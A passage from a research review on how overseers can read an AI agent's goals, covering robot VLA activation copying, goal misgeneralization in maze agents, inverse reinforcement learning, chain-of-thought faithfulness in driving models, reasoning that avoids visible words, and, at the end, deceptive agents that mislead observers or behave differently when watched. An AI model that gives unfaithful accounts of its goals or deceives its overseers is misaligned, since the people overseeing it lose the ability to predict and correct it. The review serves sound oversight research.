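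When the scene stays the same but the instruction names another object, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually goes for the scene's old target, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly goes to the place where the newly named object stood in training. The two groups used different combinations of scene and request, which may explain some of the difference, and they also measured different things. Suppose the robot is asked for the milk, and the ketchup, which was the old target, now stands where the milk stood in training. A robot that reaches for that place will pick up the ketchup, and Jiang and colleagues would count this as going for the old target. Recording both the object and the place in the same trials would help settle the question.

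### Copying activity from another task

Grant and colleagues investigated what the later activity in a VLA represents by copying it from one task into another. They recorded the activity in two late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then overwrote the activity in those layers with the recording at every step of a different task. In simulation, the hand followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, even though the robot was looking at a different scene.

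On a real arm, they recorded activity while the robot put a soft toy in a bowl and while it stacked one block on another. When they copied the stacking activity into the toy task, the arm tried to stack the blocks in all 26 runs. When they copied the toy activity into the stacking task, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. Random activity of the same strength produced the recorded task once in 48 runs. They then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed on the wrong block if one was there, or on empty air otherwise.

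Grant and colleagues conclude that the copied activity specifies places, not objects, and that this explains why VLAs fail when something moves. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it. Late layers are close to the robot's movements, so their activity should contain a reach target or a hand path even in a controller that can find objects. Replaying that activity would send the hand to the old place, much as replaying the signals to someone's arm muscles would. When Grant and colleagues did not alter the activity, the same robot went to the moved object.

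The results also vary between models. For GR00T N1.5, the copied task prevailed 57% of the time when the comparison used the planned actions, but only 7% when it used the hand's actual velocity.

In another experiment, more relevant to object goals, they gave the models no instruction and changed the activity at the positions where its words would have been. In four of the five VLAs, the right change restored the robot's choice of task, while random changes and changes taken from another task did not. Activity at these positions can therefore control what the robot does. But putting back the activity of the missing words may amount to giving the instruction again. If the word "milk" can send the arm to a remembered place, a good copy of the activity that word produces can do the same.

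Wulff and Cangelosi think their results are compatible with these. An instruction can change a robot's planned movements without changing whether it succeeds, so language may look unimportant in one kind of test and influential in another. Copying activity into every layer is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect with a quicker calculation. In their study, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. Their finding that verbs affect π0.5 slightly more than nouns is therefore doubtful, because it relies on these estimates.

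### The hand's automatic pilot

People can also fail to follow an instruction while knowing exactly what it requires. In 2000, neuroscientists in Lyon published an experiment in which people pointed quickly at a green dot on a touchscreen. In 80% of trials the dot stayed still, and in the rest it jumped left or right just as the hand began to move. When it jumped, six people had to follow it to its new place, and another six had to stop their hand at once.

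The people told to stop if the dot jumped touched its new position in 9% of the trials in which it did. They noticed their mistakes and found them frustrating. The mistakes occurred almost entirely in movements lasting between 200 and 300 milliseconds. In movements shorter than about 240 milliseconds, there was no detectable difference in how often people corrected towards the dot, whether they had been told to stop or to follow it. In movements longer than about 300 milliseconds, they could reliably stop. The researchers concluded that an "automatic pilot" corrects the hand before deliberate control can intervene.

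In another version, a green dot and a red dot swapped colours as the hand set off. This resembles an object swap, since "the green one" was now in a different place. People told to stop showed no significant tendency to follow the green dot, and those told to follow it could do so only slowly. The automatic pilot therefore seems to track a place regardless of which object is there.

The researchers then tested a 29-year-old woman with damage to the posterior parietal cortex on both sides. She could stop as quickly as other people but never made the unwanted corrections, which three people of her age made in about 10% of trials. When she had to follow the jumping dot, her corrections were mostly slow. The damage seems to have removed her fast, automatic corrections and left the deliberate ones intact. This fits the idea that the parietal cortex guides the hand during a reach, though the evidence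 comes from one patient.

A patient with frontal damage, tested only in a preliminary experiment, resembles the robots even more closely. She followed the dot every time it jumped, although she was supposed to stop and could repeat the instruction throughout. Someone who judged her goal by asking her to repeat the instruction would have been wrong in every one of those trials. An overseer that relied on a probe that recovers the word "milk" would be wrong in much the same way.

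But the robots' error is nearly the opposite of the automatic pilot's. The human hand follows the dot's latest position when it should stop, whereas the robot often goes to an old position when it should follow the object. People also regain control if they move a little more slowly, but π0.5 usually goes to the wrong place even though it receives new images several times during a reach.

Everyday slips resemble the robots' errors more closely. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason collected examples of people who meant to do one thing and did another. Sometimes a familiar routine takes over, as when someone means to stop at a shop on the way home but drives straight past. A robot that takes the ketchup because ketchup has always been the target in that scene makes a similar mistake. Sometimes people do the right thing to the wrong object, often one that resembles the right one,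 such as pouring orange juice into their coffee instead of milk. Picking up yellow lotion instead of a lemon is like this second kind of slip. Both kinds are most common when people are doing something familiar and thinking about something else.

The parallel with human slips is limited because a slip requires an intention. A slip is a mistake by the person's own standard, and people can usually say what they meant to do and correct the mistake once they notice it. π0.5 comes closest to this in the runs where it has located the object but reaches towards a remembered place instead. But when a probe finds only the word "milk", the robot may have no intention to depart from, and nothing to make it put the ketchup back.

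## What can an overseer get wrong when it reads only the reach target?

An overseer that reads only the reach target can correctly identify where an agent is going but mispredict where it will go next time, because agents with different goals can head for the same place. It can also conclude that an agent has the wrong goal when the agent is only mistaken about its surroundings. The best evidence comes from small simulated agents that navigate mazes, where researchers can move the target and test thousands of layouts.

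### The mouse that went to the corner

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a *reward function* determines what earns reward and how much. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, they always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later put it in random places, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

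This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to teach. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about. In a maze, the reach target is the square the agent is heading for. During training the cheese was always in the corner, so an overseer couldn't tell from the reach target whether the agent was after the cheese or the corner, just as with a mug that never moves.

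Even a destination the agent reaches every time can be hard to identify. In another game, the agent ran to the right, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. To test whether the agent's goal was the wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the estimates from its *critic*, a component that predicts how much reward is still to come, were highest at the wall. An overseer that relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

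### Cheese and corner inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During this agent's training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of more than 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. In the rest, it went to the corner or sometimes to neither. An overseer who had concluded from training that the agent goes to the corner would therefore have been wrong in most of the mazes, and one who had concluded that it wants the cheese would have been wrong in more than a quarter.

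Mini and colleagues could predict with 82% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the path to it was equally long. The researchers conclude that the agent has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. The results would also fit a single rule, such as "head for the corner unless there is cheese nearby".

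About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid that matches the maze's layout. In eleven channels, the active spot followed the cheese wherever the researchers put it. To test whether these channels control the agent, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from a second maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

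They also raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a chosen spot in one channel. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

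This is better evidence of control than a probe alone, but the channels would still be a poor monitor of the agent's goal because they encode the cheese's location even in mazes where the agent walks away from it. Similarly, π0.5 can locate an object and then reach for the place where it used to be.

Later researchers have found ways to read more of what an agent is about to do. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of its channels mark the squares from which the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction. An overseer could use these channels to read the planned path, but would still have to infer the goal.

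*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) needs no probe because it trains the policy as a decision tree that a person can read. In one small grid, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. The tree showed, before any testing, that the agent had learned to solve that layout rather than to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. This is closer to a failure of capability than to goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two.

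### Moving the cheese during training

An obvious remedy is to move the target during training. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a range of shares, some of them smaller, in a similar maze where the cheese was usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the agent kept pursuing the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the mazes. When the misleading cue was a dish under the cheese instead of a corner, about 1% was enough.

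An agent may learn nothing from rare exceptions. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner will average 0.99, and one that always finds the cheese will average 1. Training is never perfect, and if it can end up 0.01 short of the best possible average, it may produce either agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this.

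They recommend a different training objective, *minimax regret*. Regret measures how far the agent falls short in a particular maze:

*regret = best possible reward in this maze − reward the agent gets*

The training program searches for mazes where the agent's regret is high and uses them more often, while the agent learns to reduce its worst-case regret. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't, so the program keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest possible, its average reward is within the same margin of the highest possible for any mix of mazes.

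All the regret-based methods tested worked in the cheese maze when 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced one worked even at 1 in 100,000, but it needed the exact best possible reward for each maze. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that reward from experience.

The approach also requires designers to create situations in which the intended goal and alternative goals would lead to different behavior, and to reward the agent correctly in them. That is easy in a simulated maze, but harder for a robot that works in people's homes. Still, an overseer who knows that training included many displaced targets has better grounds for describing an agent by its object goal than an overseer who has only watched the agent succeed.

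### Yellow things and lines

An overseer may establish that an agent follows an object and still describe the object wrongly. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not learn to go to a fixed place instead. They then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned to go for yellow things.

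Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this description was wrong too. They noticed that when the original program shrank the images for the agent, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Most of the first hundred still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. These agents all went through the same training procedure and differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and training mazes.

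The likely explanation is how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red grid alone. It then can't see a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem. Another agent may rely on the green grid, in which a green line shows up and a red one doesn't.

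To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared each agent's choices in two tests on a black background. Agents' preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line. That supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. A few agents also behaved in ways no others did.

In newer experiments, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Agents trained on one object and then another also kept some attraction to the first object's colour and shape.

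The agents' preferences were fairly orderly, though. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on some of the agent's choices between pairs of objects. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Brown and Young also fitted a simple model to 298 agents, and it could predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history alone. But they trained only one agent for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that a second agent with the same history might have turned out differently.

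An overseer that describes the robot's goal as "the mug" may be too specific. A robot that has only seen one white mug among dark bottles may be after white things, or things with handles, and the difference will appear only when someone puts a white bowl on the table.

### Two rewards, one path

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The table illustrates this with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares. Each row gives a possible reward function and the best path under it.

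| Reward | Cheese at the right end | Cheese at the left end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for reaching the cheese | right, right | left, left |
| 10 for reaching the right end | right, right | right, right |
| 20 for reaching the cheese | right, right | left, left |
| 0 for everything | any path | any path |

If the cheese is always at the right end, an agent that walks right twice behaves optimally under all four. Moving the cheese separates "cheese" from "right end" but not 10 from 20, which doesn't matter because the agent will act the same either way. The last row is what Ng and Russell call a degenerate solution. Because it fits any behaviour, it can't predict what the agent will do, so they add rules of thumb that favour rewards under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives.

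Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. Some of the remaining ambiguity is as harmless as the difference between 10 and 20.

The problem is worse if the overseer can't assume, as the corridor example does, that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any reward function can then explain any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the agent plans. For example, an agent that loves cheese and always chooses the best action will behave the same in every maze as one that hates cheese and always chooses the worst action according to its own preferences, so moving the cheese won't distinguish them.

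Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the cheese-hater is hardly a more complicated explanation than an agent that wants the cheese and plans well, since it only reverses both the reward and the planning. They also argue that some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and just follows a fixed list of moves. To conclude that the agent wants the cheese, an observer has to assume something about how well it plans, and behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

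An overseer who only wants to know where the agent will go can treat the cheese-lover and the cheese-hater alike, because they always go to the same place. The difference would matter if someone improved the agent's planning, since the cheese-hater would then start to avoid the cheese. The ambiguity between cheese and corner is more pressing because it can mislead an overseer in the next maze.

In practice, an agent's path also leaves a lot of doubt about its goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four models that infer an agent's goal from its path. On the standard test, the best model picked the right goal 14% of the time after seeing a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 59% after nine tenths.

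### Right goal, wrong map

An agent can also end up in the wrong place because it is mistaken about the world. Someone who looks for a mug in the wrong cupboard still wants the mug. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, showed that standard inverse reinforcement learning infers the wrong goal when a person acts sensibly on a false idea of how the controls work. Their method observes people on tasks with known goals to estimate what they believe about the controls, then uses that estimate to infer their goals in new tasks. In a test with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

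Researchers can try to read an artificial agent's beliefs directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal. The model received the whole grid as text before each move. The researchers trained a probe, here a small neural network, to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The resulting map was right about at most 76% of the squares, but on average it placed the goal within two steps of its true position.

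They then checked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on the map decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. An overseer who saw only those moves might have concluded that the agent was heading somewhere else, when it may have been looking for the goal in slightly the wrong place.

The 58% probably overstates how many of the mistakes came from a false map. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's moves also matched the real grid about 87% of the time and the decoded map about 83%, which suggests that some of the map's errors came from the probe rather than the agent. Arghal and colleagues also did not show that the map controls the moves. Changing the activity in a single layer where the probe could read the map had no effect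 on what the agent did.

Some of the agent's detours had a different cause. When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves in that test were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. In that case, a wrong destination did reveal an attraction to something other than the goal.

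The same two explanations could apply to the mouse. It might not care about the cheese, or it might want the cheese and expect to find it in the corner. Mini and colleagues' results count against a simple mistake about where the cheese was, because the eleven channels showed the cheese's real position even when the mouse went elsewhere. But other parts of the network could still have relied on the old position, so the channels don't show which explanation is right.

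Knowing the goal would not be enough to predict the agent either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always tries to get the best result for the patient. Doctors have seen the results of both treatments, and the AI's beliefs fit those results. They now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. One set of beliefs that fits the past results gives the first treatment a 20% chance of success in these patients and the second an 80% chance. Another set fits equally well but gives them 80% and 40%. The doctors therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though they know its goal.

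## Can an agent's own account of its goal be trusted?

An overseer may want to ask an agent what it is doing and why, because behaviour can leave its goal uncertain. The answer is useful evidence, but it can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to deceive. People sometimes give reasons for a choice they didn't make, and they are poor judges of the path their own hand has taken. Some robots now write out their reasons before they move, but those reasons can be sensible and even fit the movement without having caused it.

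### Explaining the wrong choice

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected instead.

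People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including switches they identified in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

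On average, people explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. Similarly, if someone pointed to the mug, received the bottle and explained why they had wanted the bottle, their account would be wrong about the object goal as well as the purpose.

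The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) reports that people who had chosen between two jams or two teas noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

But the rate depends heavily on when and how researchers ask. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) describes a replication in Singapore with 32 people, whose typed explanations showed they had noticed 16.9% of the switches. By the time researchers had asked whether there were any problems, 75% of participants had reported switches. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), which concerns identifying people, participants detected 18.9% of switches immediately and 60.9% at some point.

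Some people may therefore notice the switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reaches this conclusion from behaviour and pupil measurements, since pupils can react to a surprise that people don't mention. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that signs of an incompetent experimenter also affect the result. But reluctance to speak up probably doesn't explain everything. According to *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people in an online experiment still accepted some outcomes they hadn't chosen, even though researchers had told them to look out for false ones.

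If a person notices the switch and politely plays along, their explanation is just as false, though they aren't sincerely mistaken. But the choices in these experiments mattered little to the people making them. Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who reaches for a beer very rarely ends up holding a glass of milk. The experiments are good evidence that a fluent, confident reason may not be the real one, but weak evidence that people are often wrong about which object they are reaching for.

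### Where the hand went

People can also misjudge how they moved even when they know what they are trying to do. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. In some trials, the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so people had to move their hand the opposite way to make it look straight.

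They did this consistently, but afterwards they greatly underestimated how far their hand had strayed. Oancea (2024) explains in *Measuring Conscious Monitoring and Metacognition of Motor Performance* that people answered by choosing from a card with 13 lines at different angles, and they tended to choose a line straighter than their hand's path. Nine of the 13 people even misjudged the direction. In a second session, they drew the direction with their eyes closed and again answered poorly. A 10-degree deviation over a 20 cm reach puts the hand about 3.5 cm to one side, so a person could honestly describe a reach as straight when it wasn't.

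In some conditions, people accept much larger deviations than the limits of 6.5 to 15 degrees found in earlier experiments. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026) had people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick, deviated the cursor by up to 30 degrees, and asked whether the movement on the screen was their own. On average, people were as likely to say yes as no at about 27 degrees, though individuals varied a lot.

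A yes-or-no answer can leave out something the person knows. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (Pereira, Skiba and colleagues, 2021), 31 people made similar joystick movements, said whether the cursor had deviated, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They detected 67% of the deviations, which averaged about 20 degrees. When they said there had been no deviation, their confidence averaged 4.63 if they were right and 3.69 if they were wrong. They were less confident when denying larger deviations.

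Oancea found something similar when 50 people tried to pick out their own reach from two paths on a screen. They did worse than expected, especially when the paths differed at the start, but were more confident when they were right. So asking people how sure they are helps identify mistaken reports about movement. It would have helped much less with the faces, because people sounded just as certain about choices they hadn't made.

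### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Some VLAs write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasons in plain words, before they produce a movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves what the robot does, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. For example, if a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, and that reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree isn't there.

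An agent's stated reasoning can improve its performance without accurately reflecting how it chooses its actions. For example, learning to describe a scene might improve how a network processes images, even if the network doesn't use the description when it plans a path.

Foutter and colleagues looked for a connection between the reasons a model writes and the path it plans. They studied Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs whose developers first train it on annotated examples and then improve it with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator compared the reasons the model wrote before and after reinforcement learning, and judged whether they had changed and whether they fitted the scene. The researchers separately checked which version's planned path was closer to the one the human driver took. If the path depends on the reasons, better paths should mostly go with better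 reasons.

The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasons had improved, but it also improved when both versions' reasons fitted the scene equally badly and when the earlier version's reasons were better. When the two versions' reasons were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved whether or not those reasons fitted the scene.

This suggests, but can't establish, that the path depends only loosely on the stated reasons. Reinforcement learning changes the whole network, so it could improve the path in other ways even if the reasons still had some influence. The 200 scenes are also split into six groups, so some comparisons include few scenes.

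### What a consistent account proves

Foutter and colleagues make the problem precise by dividing the account into steps. Applied to the mug, the steps might be:

1. **Image:** the camera shows a person holding a tea bag, a mug 20 cm to the left and a bottle 20 cm to the right.
2. **Description:** "Someone wants tea. There is a mug 20 cm to the left and a bottle 20 cm to the right."
3. **Justification:** "Tea needs a mug, so the mug 20 cm to the left is the right object."
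4. **Decision:** "Take the mug 20 cm to the left."
5. **Movement:** the hand goes 20 cm left.

In the strictest kind of faithful robot, each step depends only on the step before it:

*P(description, justification, decision, movement | image) = P(description | image) × P(justification | description) × P(decision | justification) × P(movement | decision)*

The movement here depends only on the written decision, so "take the mug" would not be enough without the mug's location. Words rarely give positions precisely enough to guide a hand, which is one reason real controllers such as π0.5 also use the image when they produce the movement. This also means the image can affect the movement without going through the written decision.

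An observer can check five links in the account. The description should fit the image, the justification should follow from the description, and the decision should follow from the justification. The movement should carry out the decision, and it should also fit the justification. Each link scores 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the observer multiplies the scores:

*consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅*

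A single broken link makes the result 0.

Suppose the robot really does produce its movement through the account. It derives the description from the image, the justification from the description, the decision from the justification and the movement from the decision, so each fits the one before it. The movement must also fit the justification, because the decision passes on everything in the justification that matters for the movement. All five scores are therefore 1, and so is their product. So if any link is broken, the robot did not produce its movement in this way.

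This proof assumes that the observer never misjudges a link and that the robot draws sensible conclusions at each step. A robot that read "take the mug" and always took the bottle would fail the check, even though it would be acting on its words.

The reverse doesn't hold. A consistent account doesn't show that the robot used it, as three imaginary robots that write the same words illustrate:

| How the robot moves | Usual places | Mug and bottle swapped | Usual places, but someone rewrites the decision to name the bottle and its place |
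|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the written decision | goes left, consistent | goes right, consistent | goes right |
| Always goes left | goes left, consistent | goes left, inconsistent | goes left |
| Finds the mug without using the words | goes left, consistent | goes right, consistent | goes left |

When the objects are in their usual places, all three accounts match the robots' actions. Swapping the objects exposes the robot that always goes left, because it still goes left when its description puts the mug on the right. The swap doesn't expose the robot that finds the mug without using the words, because one part of its network writes a correct account while another part independently moves the arm. Rewriting its stated decision does expose it, because the hand still goes to the mug.

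Foutter and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires the same kind of test. If someone changes a car's written decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right. They consider this test generally impractical as a direct training objective, so they train for consistency instead.

An agent's account of its goal can be useful even if it plays no part in the action. An overseer can use it to predict where the hand will go, as long as the part of the network that produces the account and the part that controls the hand identify the same mug. But the two parts may disagree in an unfamiliar scene.

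### Training for consistent reasons

To train for consistency, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that classifies each of the five links as consistent or inconsistent. They trained it on 40,000 driving examples, some with deliberately mismatched descriptions, justifications, decisions or paths. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro provided the labels. Four people checked 100 of the examples, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's judgment on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the link. On examples left out of its training, the critic matched the labels 87% of the time overall, but only 78% of the time on whether the justification followed from the description.

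The researchers used the critic's scores as part of the reward when they trained a driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Accounts with all links consistent | Average path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasons that match expert reasons | 57.5% | 4.28 |
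| Reward for an accurate path and a high score from the critic | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, while path error rose by about 4%. Nearly four in ten accounts still had at least one broken link. Gemini also scored these results, so some of the improvement may come from the driving model learning what Gemini in particular scores highly.

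Another reward checked the reasoning by substituting reasons from other runs, which comes closer to testing whether the words affect the path. It produced consistent accounts in only 43.9% of cases, hardly more than the reward for an accurate path did. The reward may have worked badly, but making the words affect the path is also a different aim from making them consistent.

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. In one cyclist scene, the model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The model trained with the critic planned to brake.

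The model trained with the critic gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of the hazard scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. That is about five scenes against three, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. They compared only planned paths, and no cars drove. The critic makes accounts more consistent in ordinary scenes, but there is little evidence yet that it makes them much more dependable in rare ones.

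### Reasoning without words

An overseer can at least compare written reasons with the scene and the movement, but some VLAs now do their intermediate reasoning in numbers that they never turn into words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse for controlling a robot. A written step such as "finish the first subtask" can cover many chunks of movement, so it gives little guidance about what the arm should do now.

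Their model, which builds on π0.5, first produces up to two "thoughts", each a list of numbers, and then uses them to plan the next 16 movements. During training, a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, also has to predict the right movements from these thoughts. This encourages the model to produce thoughts that another network can use, but it doesn't make them readable to a person. It also doesn't guarantee that the thoughts determine what the robot does, because the part that plans the movements also receives the images and the instruction.

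Designers have good reason to adopt this approach, because it seems to help where VLAs are weak. On LIBERO-PRO, average success rose from π0.5's 26.8% to 39.3% when objects had moved, and from 24.8% to 37.1% when the task had changed. When the researchers removed the thoughts, the model did worse on both kinds of change. This is evidence that the reasoning is functional, in Foutter and colleagues' terms, but not that it is faithful.

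The thoughts can be partly interpreted. Wu and colleagues plotted them while a robot picked up a pair of green socks. The thoughts followed different patterns depending on whether the socks started on the left or the right. When someone threw the socks from left to right during a run, the thoughts moved from the left pattern towards the right one. In another test, they hardly changed as people threw irrelevant objects into view, but shifted sharply when the green socks appeared. So the thoughts seem to reflect whether the target object is present and where it is. But the plots cover only a few runs and don't show whether changing the thoughts would redirect the arm.

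Outside robotics, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable AI systems increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. With a robot like Wu and colleagues', an overseer could train a probe to translate the robot's thoughts into words such as "green socks, on the left". But the translation would be another account of the robot's goal, and it too might have no effect on what the robot does.

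## How does deception affect each level?

An agent deceives when its behaviour misleads the observer for a reason, not when it gives a wrong account of its goal by mistake or the observer misreads an honest movement. It can lie about which object it is after, start its reach in a misleading direction, or openly take an object for a purpose it hides. The reach target exposes the lie, and the object goal can expose the misleading reach, but neither exposes the hidden purpose. Nearly all the evidence about deceptive movement comes from people lifting things or playing sport.

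### Telling deception from error

Behaviour is *deceptive* if the agent, or the process that shaped the agent, selected it because it gives an observer a false belief. The selection can happen when the agent acts, as when a card player bluffs, or earlier, while the agent was learning. An *error* can give the observer the same false belief, but the agent's behaviour wasn't selected for that effect. When π0.5 takes the ketchup after someone asks for the milk, an onlooker who trusted the instruction will be wrong about where the hand is going, but the movement comes from habit and doesn't depend on the onlooker.

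Researchers could test whether an agent is deceiving or making an error by keeping the scene and the instruction fixed and comparing what the agent does with and without an observer. An error should stay the same, but deception should vary with who is watching and what they already know, because an agent gains nothing by trying to mislead when no one is present or when the observer knows the truth.

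The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A person standing beside the table changes the camera image, which might confuse a VLA and cause new errors, so a fair comparison would need a control such as a person who is present but facing away. An agent that learned a misleading habit while people were always watching may also keep the habit when they leave.

### Faking a weight

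*Using kinematics to perceive expectations and deception* (2025) describes Runeson and Frykholm's classic 1983 experiments on deceptive movement, which used films showing only reflective patches on the actor's body. In one experiment, actors who knew how heavy an object was walked up to it, and the film stopped just before they lifted it. Three viewers judged every weight correctly, and two more made only one mistake each. The actors' bodies had evidently shown how heavy they expected the object to be before they touched it.

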